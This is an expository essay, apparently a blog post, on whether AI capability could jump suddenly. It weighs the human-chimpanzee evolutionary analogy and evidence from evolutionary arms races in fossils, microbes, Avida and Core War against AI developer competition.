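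However, the selection coefficient s measures extra offspring, not extra intelligence. If hominids all preferred the cleverest mates, a barely noticeable mental improvement could have led to many more children. Yudkowsky accepts that this would weaken his conclusion, but thinks that finding diminishing returns in the record requires a "baroque interpretation" of it.

Even if Yudkowsky is right that returns did not diminish, it doesn't follow that intelligence jumped. If each unit of selection added the same amount of intelligence, intelligence would rise steadily under steady selection. He forecasts a sudden jump because of feedback, in which an AI system becomes good enough to speed up its own improvement, but no hominid ever redesigned its own brain. The fossil record is therefore better evidence that no great obstacle lies just above ape-level intelligence than that an intelligence explosion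 will occur.

The evolutionary record is also hard to apply to machines that developed differently. Yudkowsky says he would be astonished if engineers needed 80 years to build something like *Homo erectus* and then another 90 to reach modern humans, because the two brains are mostly alike. He compares human intelligence to the icing on a chimpanzee cake. But he allows that an AI system might match *Homo erectus* on most tasks without being built like one, and then the remaining distance to humans could be anything. For example, a language model that writes software but has never handled a stone doesn't correspond to any stage between ape and human.

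### Selection for something else

The most influential reply is Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He expects a "slow takeoff", in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. His general reason is that people can usually build a slightly worse version of a thing before they build the thing itself, though apes and humans look like an exception.

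Christiano attributes the exception to what natural selection favoured. A chimpanzee's success depends on finding food, avoiding leopards and handling its rivals, and hardly at all on inventing technology or passing on knowledge. A few simple changes might have made apes far better at inventing and teaching long ago, but selection didn't favour those changes. Selection also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by teaching the next generation, although the group gains enormously. So hominids could have improved gradually at leaving offspring while their technology improved suddenly. Similarly, product features that nobody is trying to improve often change abruptly. AI developers want useful systems from the start, so Christiano argues that usefulness should rise without a comparable leap.

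In a published debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky called the reply an argument from ignorance, because it goes from "evolution was different" to "we can go back to assuming that progress is smooth". He argued that chimpanzees can't build a nuclear power station because they aren't general enough. The job takes nuclear physics, chemistry and metallurgy, and no animal's ancestors ever practised any of them. Humans learned all three with brains that selection had shaped for chipping flint and outwitting other humans. In his view, a fairly small number of genes made that possible, so a small change to the chimpanzee's design must be enough to produce a far more general one, whatever selection was favouring.

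This is a good argument that such designs exist, but a much weaker one that AI developers will come across one suddenly. Apes went millions of years without anything rewarding them for general ability, whereas developers test every new model on mathematics, programming, law and medicine, and keep whatever improves the results. Yudkowsky grants part of this, agreeing that generality should rise at least somewhat differently when people are selecting for it, and that training on huge datasets produces a shallow kind of generality earlier than evolution did.

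Yudkowsky's and Christiano's views are closer than their dispute suggests. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the debate, reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### Would simple changes have been enough?

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that Christiano's reply depends on two doubtful claims. The first is that simple changes to chimpanzees, or to other animals, would have made them much better at accumulating culture, which he gave a 50% probability. The second is that people will continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their AI systems, which he gave 30%.

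The claim about chimpanzees matters because their lack of culture has several possible explanations. Ngo estimated the probability that each of three was the main reason. The first, at 40%, is that culture may be of little use to an animal until its memory, reasoning and social skills are nearly human. The second, at 45%, is that culture may be useful but not directly favoured by selection, because language needs both a speaker and a listener, and listeners need some protection against lies. The third, at 15%, is that culture may be too complicated for an ape's brain to acquire. Only the second fits Christiano's account well. If either of the others is right, progress towards civilisation speeds up sharply at some point wherever one starts, and AI developers might encounter the same effect.

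Ngo supports the first explanation with a calculation. If learners copy a skill correctly with probability p, the average number of attempts up to and including the first failure is 1 ÷ (1 − p). That is 10 attempts when p is 90%, 20 when it is 95% and 100 when it is 99%. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore make traditions last many times longer, which would give people more to build on. Readers objected that some skills are easier to copy than others, as catching a fish is easier than building a house, so the number of skills a group can keep might rise gradually even if each one becomes stable quite abruptly. Ngo accepted the point, but thought accurate copying would matter more when one skill depends on another.

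He doubts the explanation based on selection because many animals have evolved altruism despite the same problems of trust, often by starting among relatives. If a little culture would have been valuable to apes, it is odd that culture never started the same way. Still, he finds it plausible that a few thousand years of deliberate breeding could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

Ngo lists ways AI developers could overlook something for a long time. Most of the field dropped neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Computing power keeps growing while an idea is neglected, so one that would have made a modest difference on the computers of 2010 might make an enormous one if researchers first try it in 2030. Developers also select for usefulness only indirectly, by training systems on whatever they can measure,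 such as predicting text, and hoping that the resulting skills carry over. This makes their position a little more like evolution's than Christiano suggests.

If both claims have to be true and they are independent, Christiano's reply has a 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% chance of working. One reader made this calculation and asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff. Ngo answered that an argument several levels down leaves out most of what matters, and that at each level he was less sure he was arguing about the right thing. Others pointed out that the claim about chimpanzees can support either side, because if simple changes would transform an ape, simple changes might also transform a neural network.

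The best answer to Ngo is that Christiano's reply only requires developers to judge their systems by usefulness. Developers could be as clumsy as natural selection and still see fairly smooth progress in what they select for. Similarly, a physicist who has spent years learning physics might pick up abstract algebra in a month because her research needs it. Her knowledge of algebra would jump but her knowledge of physics wouldn't, and we couldn't judge how bright she is from either. Developers may still overlook ideas, as Ngo worries, but when thousands of people are looking, an oversight will usually last less time than one that persisted for most of the history of apes.

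### Knowledge that accumulates

The whole exchange assumes that culture is what separates humans from apes. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich defends this view in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), arguing that individual humans are not especially good at solving problems from scratch. For example, in 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers had brains as large as anyone's, but they had not learned all the steps by which the Yandruwandha prepared nardoo, a local fern. These steps remove an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. Burke and Wills ate nardoo without fully preparing it, and both died. Their companion John King, whom the Yandruwandha took in, survived.

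Henrich also explains why such a powerful ability is rare. A brain that is good at learning from others takes a lot of resources to grow and maintain. It is worth having only if others already know something useful, but they won't know much until somebody has such a brain. Once hominids got past this obstacle, growing knowledge could favor better brains, and better brains could add to that knowledge. On this account, the big difference between humans and chimpanzees comes much more from a store of knowledge that nobody invented alone than from the intelligence of any one person.

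Yudkowsky considered this possibility in 2013 under the name "one-time gains". If most of the human advantage came from starting to share knowledge, an AI system can't repeat that gain with a bigger brain, because humans have already crossed that threshold. He grants that going from sharing nothing to sharing 1% of what people learn might be worth much more than going from 1% to 99%. However, he points out that the printing press seems to have brought far larger gains than one would expect if speech and writing had already supplied most of the benefit. He is willing to believe that hominids crossed some thresholds, but is "extremely skeptical" that no large ones remain, since people can't copy skills directly from one head to another or expand onto extra hardware. That seems reasonable, but it gives no reason to think that the next threshold is close or that AI will cross it quickly.

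Another defence of the argument separates the ability to learn from what someone has learned. *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds* observes that cavemen may have had nearly the same learning potential as modern people, while being far worse at achieving things in a world full of tools. A small rise in potential could then lead to a huge rise in trained ability once there is enough to learn. If so, an AI that learns slightly better than its predecessor could become much more capable from the same training text. But unlike cavemen, current models have already been trained on most of what people have put on the internet, so an improvement in learning would not be amplified by a first exposure to human knowledge.

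### Apes, children and fossil brains

Experiments with young children come closest to testing whether humans start out with better brains or better ways of learning from others. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children and chimpanzees both averaged about 68% on physical problems, such as following a hidden reward, comparing quantities and choosing the right tool, while the orangutans averaged 59%. The children averaged about 74% on social problems, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, while the apes averaged about 35%.

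These results are evidence against the inference that better individual brains explain the gap, at least for reasoning about objects, but they don't refute it. A 2014 study by Victoria Wobber and colleagues extended the comparison to age four, by which time children were ahead on physical problems too. Four-year-olds have had two more years of teaching, so culture could explain the change, but so could a brain that develops for longer. Having human experimenters may also have helped the children on social tasks.

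Other experiments measure how well groups build on earlier solutions. In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages. Each stage required the solution to the one before and gave a better reward. After 30 hours, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the final stage. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children taught one another, shared their rewards and copied more than the chimpanzees and capuchins did.

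Chimpanzees can learn by watching others a skill they didn't work out for themselves. In 2024 Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported that none of 66 chimpanzees in a Zambian sanctuary worked out in three months how to get peanuts from a machine. After the researchers trained one animal in each of two groups, 14 others learned to do it. This makes it less likely that culture was too complicated for an ape's brain, the explanation to which Ngo already gave the least weight. It doesn't settle whether copying slightly better would have transformed chimpanzees' lives, which is what Ngo and Christiano disagree about.

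Humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has shown that this is roughly the number expected for a primate with a brain as heavy as ours, so the human brain looks like a scaled-up primate brain. That supports the premise that the physical change was modest. But size alone can't explain what sets humans apart. The long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, the outer layer of the brain associated with complex thought, compared with about 16 billion in humans, and Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours.

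A threefold difference in brain size is small by the standards of AI. A network with three times as many adjustable parameters, trained on three times as much data, needs about nine times the computation. The computation used in the largest training runs grew about 5,000-fold between 2020 and 2025, which is nearly four successive ninefold increases. If tripling the size of an ape's brain were enough by itself to produce a human, AI developers would already have had several chances to see an equivalent jump, though it could still be ahead.

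Fossils suggest that no hominin with a much larger brain appeared suddenly. In 2024 Thomas Püschel and colleagues analysed hominin fossils spanning seven million years and found that brains had grown gradually within each species, with no sign of leaps when a new species appeared. They also found that the growth was faster in recent species, including Neanderthals and modern humans. The growth wasn't constant, since Gingerich found that most of it happened in two periods with little between them.

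This rules out the version of the human-chimpanzee argument in which the brain itself made the jump. It doesn't count against Yudkowsky's version, because he assumes that brains grew steadily while their effects did not. It fits the cultural account equally well. We can't tell from the fossils whether the brain crossed a threshold of generality or a threshold in its ability to copy others.

Comparing only living species is misleading. Chimpanzees and humans seem so far apart partly because every species in between has died out. *Homo erectus* made handaxes and spread across Asia, and Neanderthals made stone-tipped spears and probably glue. If they were still alive, we would see a series of steps instead of a gap. Any jump also came long after most of the growth in brains. Handaxes stayed much the same for over a million years while brains were growing, and people with brains like ours lived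 as hunters for most of their history before anyone farmed.

### What AI would have to repeat

In 2023 Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, used the cultural account to argue that human evolution is no evidence at all for a sudden jump in AI. In most animals, nearly everything an individual learns dies with it, and only genes carry over. Humans found a way round this. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small adjustments a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives

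2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion adjustments.

Natural selection makes one step per generation. Even if only 1/10,000 of what people learn survives in their culture, culture still moves more than 100,000 times as fast. On this view, a vast amount of learning was being lost, and hominids leapt ahead when they began to pass some of it on.

The figure of 100,000 is only an illustration, because it treats one adjustment in one brain as equal to a whole generation of selection, and the share that survives is a guess. It also makes the jump look more sudden than it was. By Hanson's figures, human populations took about 225,000 years to double before farming, although they had some culture throughout. The share of knowledge that people kept was probably tiny at first and grew as populations became larger and denser. Pope's explanation depends only on the waste having been enormous, which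 is hard to deny.

He then argues that AI training has no comparable waste to recover. Developers don't train billions of separate learners, delete them all and keep a slight change in the design. They put most of their computation into one large model. Each new model does start more or less from scratch, but it is also much bigger than the last. If every run uses five times as much computation as the one before, all the earlier runs together amount to

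1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 + … = 1/4

of the newest one. Inheriting everything its predecessors learned would save a new model at most a quarter of its training, which is nothing like a factor of 100,000.

Models can already learn from one another more directly. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a small model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its much larger model R1. The small model then solved 72.6% of the problems from a mathematics competition, compared with 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead. So one model can pass abilities to another, and doing so takes little computing power. But the small model did not surpass R1, which scored 79.8%. Human culture became powerful because each generation added to what it received. In a close AI equivalent, each model would discover something new without people supplying it, and pass it on reliably so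 that the next model starts from a higher level. Some of this already happens when models are trained on their own solutions to problems that a computer can check, such as proofs and programs.

Pope's comparison leaves out what models do after training. When a model helps a user fix a program, its parameters usually don't change, so whatever it worked out is lost unless someone records it, much as an animal's knowledge is lost when it dies. Google announced in July 2025 that its products were processing 980 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a month, or nearly 12,000 trillion a year. One of the largest publicly described training sets, for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, contained about 36 trillion. A large company's models may therefore process about 300 times as much text in a year as a single model is trained on. Much of that text is repetitive, and companies do use some of it to train later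 models. Even so, more is wasted here than in the training runs, though a ratio of 300 to one is still millions of times smaller than the billion-to-one ratio between a brain's adjustments and a step of natural selection.

In 2025, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, made what amounts to a new version of the human-chimpanzee argument. He thinks today's models mainly lack the ability to learn on the job as a human employee does, and he expects a large, sudden jump in their value when developers supply it. Copies of one model could do thousands of different jobs and pool what they learned, which no group of humans can do.

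This is a better candidate for a jump than a slightly bigger brain, because it includes both a specific missing ability and an explanation of why adding it would matter. But Christiano's reply is also most convincing in cases like this. Apes gained nothing from a partial capacity for culture, whereas customers will pay for a model that has only part of this ability. Developers already sell models that keep notes between conversations and read long records of earlier work, and they retrain them every few months. Each of these methods recovers some of the learning that would otherwise be lost, so any final breakthrough will add less at once.

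## Do arms races speed up change? Theory, fossils and experiments

Developers release partial versions of an ability because customers will pay for them and because a rival might release one first. This rivalry could make the whole field improve faster. Biologists have studied the same possibility in predators and prey, and in parasites and hosts, for about half a century. They have good evidence that rivalry can speed up evolution, although rivals often keep changing without getting better.

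### How an arms race works

In 1979 the biologists Dawkins and Krebs set out a theory of evolutionary arms races in *Arms races between and within species*. They call a race asymmetric if the two sides do different things, as when a fox chases and a rabbit flees. It is symmetric if both sides compete at the same thing, as male deer do when they fight with their antlers. They doubt that symmetric races between species matter much, because competing species tend to evolve differences that reduce the competition. Two finch species that eat the same seeds, for example, may evolve different beaks and stop competing. Male deer that compete for the same females can't avoid each other in this way, so symmetric races are more likely within a species.

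One side may also be under stronger selection. A fox that loses a chase misses a meal but can hunt again and still raise cubs, while a rabbit that loses has no more offspring. Being slow therefore reduces a rabbit's expected number of offspring more than a fox's, so rabbits should evolve faster. Dawkins and Krebs call this the life-dinner principle, because the rabbit runs for its life and the fox only for its dinner.

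The strength of selection on each side also depends on how often it meets the other. Every cuckoo grew up in the nest of a bird that its mother had fooled, whereas many host birds never see a cuckoo. If cuckoos lay in 5% of nests, a mutation that helps hosts recognise cuckoo eggs is useful in only one nest in 20. Selection on the hosts is then weak, even though a cuckoo chick usually destroys the whole brood. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko, in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, describe this "rare-enemy principle" as opposing the life-dinner principle.

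Dawkins and Krebs thought a race could end in several ways. One side may drive the other extinct, or reach its own optimum and keep the other from reaching one. Both may reach an optimum, as flowers and the bees that pollinate them seem to have done. Or the race may have no stable end and continue in cycles.

### Why better prey may not lead to better predators

In 1986 the ecologist Peter Abrams argued that the comparison with an arms race often fails for predators, because they don't necessarily get better at hunting when their prey get better at escaping.

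A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a fox's catch equals its hunting skill multiplied by how easy rabbits are to catch and by the number of rabbits. Greater skill requires more food, for example to maintain bigger muscles. If rabbits become twice as hard to catch, each fox catches half as many. A 10% gain in skill now brings in half as many extra rabbits as before but requires just as much extra food, so selection for skill gets weaker. Hungry foxes raise fewer cubs, and with fewer foxes, rabbits multiply. Once rabbits are twice as common, each fox catches as many as it did at the start, and the same gain in skill brings in as many extra rabbits as it did then, so the change in rabbits puts no lasting pressure on foxes to improve.

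In symbols, let x be the amount a fox invests in hunting, s(x) the skill this gives it, v the ease of catching a rabbit and N the number of rabbits. Let c(x) be the food the fox needs to pay for its skill, stay alive and replace itself. The fox's surplus is s(x)vN − c(x). Selection favours the investment at which a little more of it would add nothing to the surplus:

s′(x)vN = c′(x),

where the dash means the rate of increase with x. In a stable population foxes just replace themselves, so the surplus is zero and

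s(x)vN = c(x).

Dividing one equation by the other gives

s′(x) ÷ s(x) = c′(x) ÷ c(x).

Both v and N have cancelled out, so the best investment doesn't depend on how elusive the rabbits are.

This result depends on the multiplication and on stable populations. If a fox could catch only rabbits slower than itself, the difference in speed would matter, and faster rabbits could leave all but the fastest foxes with nothing to eat. In models where populations keep rising and falling, predators often do improve when prey do. In the stable version of the model, prey always respond to better predators by getting better at escaping, because a more dangerous predator makes escape more valuable.

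### The Red Queen

Both sides can also keep evolving while neither gains on the other. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen reported that in many groups of fossil animals, the chance of extinction did not seem to depend on how long a lineage had already lasted. If each genus (a group of closely related species) had a 10% chance of dying out every million years, about 350 of 1,000 genera would last ten million years and about 120 would last twenty million. The survivors would be no safer than new genera, despite having had millions of years to adapt. Van Valen proposed that this happens because their competitors, predators and parasites adapt too. He called the idea the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

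In *Running with the Red Queen*, Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014) note that other researchers have questioned the fossil evidence for a constant risk of extinction. But the idea that species must keep evolving because their enemies do has been very influential. The paper divides these evolutionary contests into three kinds.

| Kind of contest | What helps each side | Does ability keep rising? | Example |
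|---|---|---|---|
| Fluctuating | Hosts benefit from being a rare type, parasites from matching the common one | No, old types come back | Water fleas and their parasites |
| Escalatory | Having more of a trait than the opponent | Yes, until costs or limits stop it | The fruit walls of camellias and the snouts of the weevils that bore into them |
| Chase | Victims benefit from being different, attackers from matching them, in many traits at once | Not necessarily | Pine cones and the bills of the crossbills that eat their seeds |

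Fluctuating selection can be very fast. If a parasite adapts to the most common type of host, that type becomes rarer within a few generations and the parasite has to adapt to another. As with the finches' beaks, these changes can cancel out, leaving hosts no harder to infect than before.

In 2007 Ellen Decaestecker and colleagues tested this by reviving water fleas and their parasites from dormant eggs and spores in layers of pond mud. They exposed the fleas to parasites from earlier, contemporary and later layers. Contemporary parasites infected the most fleas, which suggests that parasites had been adapting to whichever fleas were common at the time. If parasites had simply been getting better at infecting fleas, the later ones should have infected the most.

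### What fossils show about speed

The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij made the best-known fossil case for escalation. In 1977 he reported that crabs, fish and snails that could crush or drill shells became more common in the seas during the Mesozoic era, between about 250 and 66 million years ago. So did prey with thick shells, spines and narrow openings, while loosely coiled snails became rarer. Vermeij thinks that species adapt mainly to their enemies. A snail evolves a thicker shell because of crabs, but a crab evolves more in response to the fish that eat it and the crabs that compete with it than to the snail. Animals across a whole community can therefore become better armed without any two species adapting to each other in turn.

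Bigger predators drill bigger holes in shells, so fossil drill holes are evidence of predator size. In 2017 Adiël Klompmaker and colleagues compared holes in shells from roughly the last 500 million years. The holes became much larger, but the prey stayed about the same size. This supports Vermeij's claim that predators became more powerful, but the trend was slow. Even if holes became ten times as wide over 450 million years, the rate would be only 0.005 darwins. Human brains grew about 80 times as fast, although part of that difference comes from measuring the holes over a much longer interval.

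Running mammals fit the theory less well. If deer and wolves had been in an arms race, their legs should have lengthened at about the same time. In 1993 Christine Janis and Patricia Wilhelm compared leg-bone proportions in fossil mammals and found that hoofed mammals had legs like those of modern runners about 20 million years before carnivores had legs like those of modern pursuit hunters. They suggested that longer legs saved energy as forests gave way to open country and animals had to travel further for food. If they are right, the speed of a modern deer is mostly a by-product of changes in vegetation.

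The evidence on brains is mixed. In 1973 Harry Jerison reported that both carnivores and hoofed mammals had evolved larger brains for their body size over the last 60 million years, with carnivores ahead throughout. This looked like an arms race in intelligence, but Leonard Radinsky later disputed the carnivores' lead. In 2022 Ornella Bertrand and colleagues found that after the dinosaurs died out, mammals' bodies at first grew faster than their brains. Relative brain size began to rise only about ten million years later. Increased competition is a plausible explanation, but the climate and the forests were changing too.

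Many palaeontologists think most evolution happens when the physical environment changes. Anthony Barnosky named this view the Court Jester hypothesis, because changes in climate or geography are as unpredictable as a jester. In a 2009 review, Michael Benton argued that both views can be right, with rivalry mattering most locally and over short periods, and climate and geology mattering most across continents and over millions of years. In 2011, Thomas Ezard and colleagues found a similarly mixed result for foraminifera, single-celled sea creatures with an unusually complete fossil record. The number of existing species affected the origin of new ones more than climate did, while climate had more effect on extinctions.

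None of these studies can show how much rivalry speeds up evolution, because nobody can find out how snails would have evolved without crabs. Fossil layers are also often thousands of years apart, long enough for a population to adapt to its parasites, lose the adaptation and regain it many times.

### Viruses with and without a rival

Experiments with microbes can supply the missing comparison. In *Antagonistic coevolution accelerates molecular evolution* (2010), Paterson, Vogwill and colleagues started 12 identical cultures of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. They moved 1% of each population to fresh food every 48 hours, 12 times in all. In six cultures, bacteria and phages evolved together. In the other six, the researchers killed the bacteria at each transfer and gave the surviving phages ten million cells of the original strain, so the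 phages could evolve but their hosts could not. They then sequenced the phages' genomes.

| Measure of phage evolution | Host also evolving | Host fixed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic distance from the original phage | 22.7 | 11.1 | 2.0 |
| Number of mutated sites | 52.8 | 37.5 | 1.4 |
| Genetic distance in the tail-fibre gene | 10.86 | 4.51 | 2.4 |
| Genetic distance in another attachment gene | 1.79 | 0.17 | 10.5 |

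Paterson and colleagues found that phages with an evolving host changed about twice as much in 24 days as phages whose host didn't evolve. The extra change was concentrated in four genes that probably help the phage attach to bacteria, which is where an arms race should have its effect. Most of the other genes changed by similar amounts in both groups, and the phage populations didn't differ significantly in size, so the phages weren't evolving faster simply because they mutated or reproduced more.

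The coevolved phages could also infect bacteria from several of the coevolved populations, whereas phages raised on the fixed host could infect none of them. The evolving bacteria sped up phage evolution mainly by continually creating new problems for the phages to solve. A phage evolving against the original bacteria soon picks up the most useful mutations and has less left to gain, so the ratio would probably have been larger in a longer experiment.

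Other experiments also found that arms races speed up evolution. Kashiwagi and Yomo (2011), in *Ongoing Phenotypic and Genomic Changes in Experimental Coevolution of RNA Bacteriophage Qβ*, found that a different phage evolved 3.4 times as fast when its host could evolve too. Hosts also change more, and in *Accelerated Genomic Evolution and Divergence of Escherichia coli Under Phage Infection Stress*, researchers found 19 mutated sites in their bacteria, 16 of them only in populations that had lived with phages. Nair, Vasse and colleagues (2019), in *Bacterial predator-prey coevolution accelerates genome evolution and selects on virulence-associated prey defences*, report faster evolution when bacteria prey on other bacteria.

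Cooperation can also speed up evolution. *Synergistic coevolution accelerates genome evolution* paired strains of *E. coli* that each needed an amino acid made by the other, and found that they evolved faster than bacteria growing alone. Evolution may speed up whenever an organism depends on something else that keeps evolving, whether an enemy or a partner.

### Faster change, but not always improvement

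A genome can change quickly while the organism gets worse at other things. In *Osmotic conditions shape fitness gains and resistance mechanisms*, *E. coli* and the phage T4 each became consistently fitter when they evolved separately, but when they evolved together, the gains were smaller and fitness sometimes fell. Mutations in three genes for RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, were common in bacteria that evolved alone, but none appeared in bacteria that evolved with the phage. Evolving defences against the phage seems to have displaced mutations that would have helped the bacteria grow.

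Dennehy (2012), in *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?*, compares this to rival countries that spend money on guns instead of butter. He describes an experiment in which Quan-Guo Zhang and Angus Buckling slowly raised the temperature of phage cultures. Phages with a fixed host survived the warming better than phages whose host was evolving. The evolving host had kept the phage population smaller, and Zhang and Buckling estimated that this smaller population had about a tenth as many beneficial mutations to draw on.

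Escalation also slows down. In *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection*, Hall, Scanlan and colleagues (2011) followed the same bacterium and phage that Paterson had used, but for longer. At first the bacteria resisted more and more kinds of phage, and the phages infected more and more kinds of bacteria. Then both measures levelled off at intermediate values, but which types were common kept changing. Dennehy points out that some populations contained bacteria that resisted every phage, or phages that infected every host. Useful mutations had therefore not run out, but these generalists didn't take over, probably because such broad resistance or infectivity reduced their fitness too much in other ways.

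If escalation stops because the traits involved reduce fitness in other ways, it should last longer where that reduction is small, and the evidence mostly supports this. Brockhurst and colleagues report that the same bacterium and phage escalate in a nutrient-rich broth but show only fluctuating selection in soil, where food is scarce and resistance reduces fitness more. Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, also found less fluctuating selection with more nutrients. However, according to *Rapidly fluctuating environments constrain coevolutionary arms races by impeding selective sweeps*, rapid switching between rich and poor conditions holds back escalation, because a useful mutation has less chance to spread through the whole population before conditions change.

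It's less clear whether more rivals speed up a race. In *High parasite diversity accelerates host adaptation and diversification*, Betts, Gray and colleagues exposed bacteria to different numbers of kinds of phage. With more kinds, the bacteria evolved faster and escalation largely replaced fluctuating selection, but the phages became less able to infect them. In *Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution*, Castledine, Sierocinski and colleagues (2022) found that diversity held the race back. They compared one variant of a phage with a mixture of two, a much smaller difference than adding several distinct phages, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

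Many arms races in the laboratory stop after the first step. Dennehy lists 24 experiments with phages and bacteria and counts a cycle as the evolution of resistance followed by a phage that overcomes it. In 11 of them, the bacteria became resistant and the phage never overcame the resistance. Only three went beyond two and a half cycles, including the experiments with Paterson's bacterium and phage. Many different mutations can make a bacterium resistant, often by removing or altering the molecule to which the phage attaches. The phage needs one of the much rarer mutations that let it attach in a new way. Richard Lenski and Bruce Levin estimated that in one of their cultures, a suitable phage would take more than seven years to appear. Paterson's factor of two therefore comes from an unusually evenly matched pair, and we shouldn't expect every rivalry to have the same effect.

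### Races between programs

Software allows much longer experiments. In *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (2013), Wagner, Zaman and colleagues used Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves with random mutations. The programs move around a 251-by-251 grid and need food to reproduce. The researchers added an instruction that lets one program attack another, so that predators could evolve from the same ancestors as their prey. They ran 30 populations with predators and 30 without for about 19,500 prey generations.

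Prey that evolved with predators based 9.4% of their actions on information from their surroundings, compared with 5.0% for prey that evolved without them. The prey also became harder to catch, and the predators improved as well. When the researchers put prey from different times with predators from the middle of the same run, attack rates fell steadily from 0.94 for the earliest prey to 0.64 for the latest.

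The prey tried more combinations of moving and turning, and 27 of the 30 populations settled on a way of moving that prey without predators never found. Wagner and colleagues call this a strategy chase. Most of the change wasn't simple escalation. The prey kept getting harder to catch during long periods when their use of information hardly changed, and neither side ended up moving at the highest speeds it had tried.

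The hunted prey also became better at competing in a world without predators. When the researchers put them there alongside prey that had never faced predators, the descendants of the hunted prey usually became the majority. A typical hunted population won 23 or 24 of its 30 contests, compared with 7 for a typical unhunted one. The hunted prey had apparently reused their ability to sense predators to find food. This is nearly the opposite of the result with T4, where a rival held back improvement in general fitness.

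Barriers that made the grid more complicated had no detectable effect on the prey's use of information. The barriers never moved, so this result is not good evidence for the Red Queen over the Court Jester hypothesis, which is about environments that change. The design also helped the race to continue, because attacks could not succeed when fewer than 700 prey were left, so the predators could never wipe them out.

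*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to speed up the search for better programs in Core War, a game from 1984. Short programs called warriors share a memory of about 8,000 cells, and each tries to make the others crash, for example by writing an instruction into their path that stops them. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, rewrite the warriors instead of making random changes, and kept those that fought best.

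The researchers began with fixed opponents, 294 warriors written by people. A warrior that the model wrote without evolution beat only 1.7% of them. The researchers then evolved a separate warrior against each opponent, and together these evolved warriors could beat or tie 96.3% of the human-written ones. But a typical evolved warrior could beat or tie only 27.9%, because it had specialised in its own opponent.

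In the arms race, each new warrior had to fight all the earlier winners at once. Over successive rounds, warriors did better against 317 human-written ones they had never faced, and one of the best beat 80% of them. We can't credit all of the improvement to rivalry, because each round also added more search, starting from the previous winners. Still, varied opponents are a natural explanation for why warriors became less specialised.

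The warriors' behaviour changed less and less from round to round. This was partly built into the experiment, because the newest opponent is one of two in the second round but one of ten in the tenth, so it has less effect on which warriors win. The earlier winners also never evolved in response, as living rivals would. Separate runs converged on similar behaviour through different code. That result was harder to predict than the slowing, and it may mean that the game has one generally good way to fight.

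When each warrior had to beat only the previous winner, many sets of three also formed cycles in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, as in rock-paper-scissors. A warrior that never meets an old strategy can lose its defence against it, and then the old strategy works again. Training against as many as ten earlier winners reduced the number of cycles by 77%.

Go provides a faster example. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the game entirely by playing against itself. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. By then its improvement had been slowing for some time. Self-play can still leave weaknesses. In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program that beat KataGo, another superhuman Go program trained by self-play, in more than 97% of games. Their program did not play Go well. It won by tricking KataGo into serious blunders,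 a method that human experts could learn.

None of these experiments produced unlimited improvement. The bacteria and phages levelled off and then fluctuated. The warriors kept improving while their behaviour changed more slowly, and they went through cycles when they faced too few old opponents. The Avida prey were still getting harder to catch when the experiment stopped, so nobody knows how hard to catch they would have become.

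### Do the conditions hold for AI developers?

Rivalry speeds up evolution most when both sides can respond and both have a lot to lose. For ability to keep rising as well, success must depend on having more of the same trait, and the drawbacks of having more must not become too great.

AI developers can respond to one another. They buy similar chips, hire each other's staff, read many of the same papers and can study a rival's product the day it comes out. They can often copy the general idea behind a competitor's success, while a phage has to wait for a rare mutation. One side is therefore less likely to fail to respond, as happened in many of the phage experiments.

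OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling AI and could fail if their models fell far behind, while Google would still have its advertising business, at least for a while. By the life-dinner principle, the specialised companies should try harder because they have more to lose. But a company with other income can keep paying to compete after its rivals run out of money.

Developers also compete in roughly the same direction, since customers compare their models on programming, mathematics and office work. But competing species often evolve apart, which weakens the competition between them. Brockhurst and colleagues think that competition between species is therefore generally unlikely to keep evolution going. AI companies can diverge too, for example if one concentrates on software engineers and another on cheap models for phones. At the moment, the leading companies don't seem to be diverging,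 because they're all trying to build the most capable general model.

Costs have not yet stopped the escalation. Investors' money sustains developers roughly as rich broth sustains bacteria. If it became scarce, we would expect more specialisation and slower gains in general ability. AI models are less likely than bacteria to lose an old ability unnoticed, because developers test new models on old tasks as well as new ones, much as the later warriors had to fight all the earlier winners.

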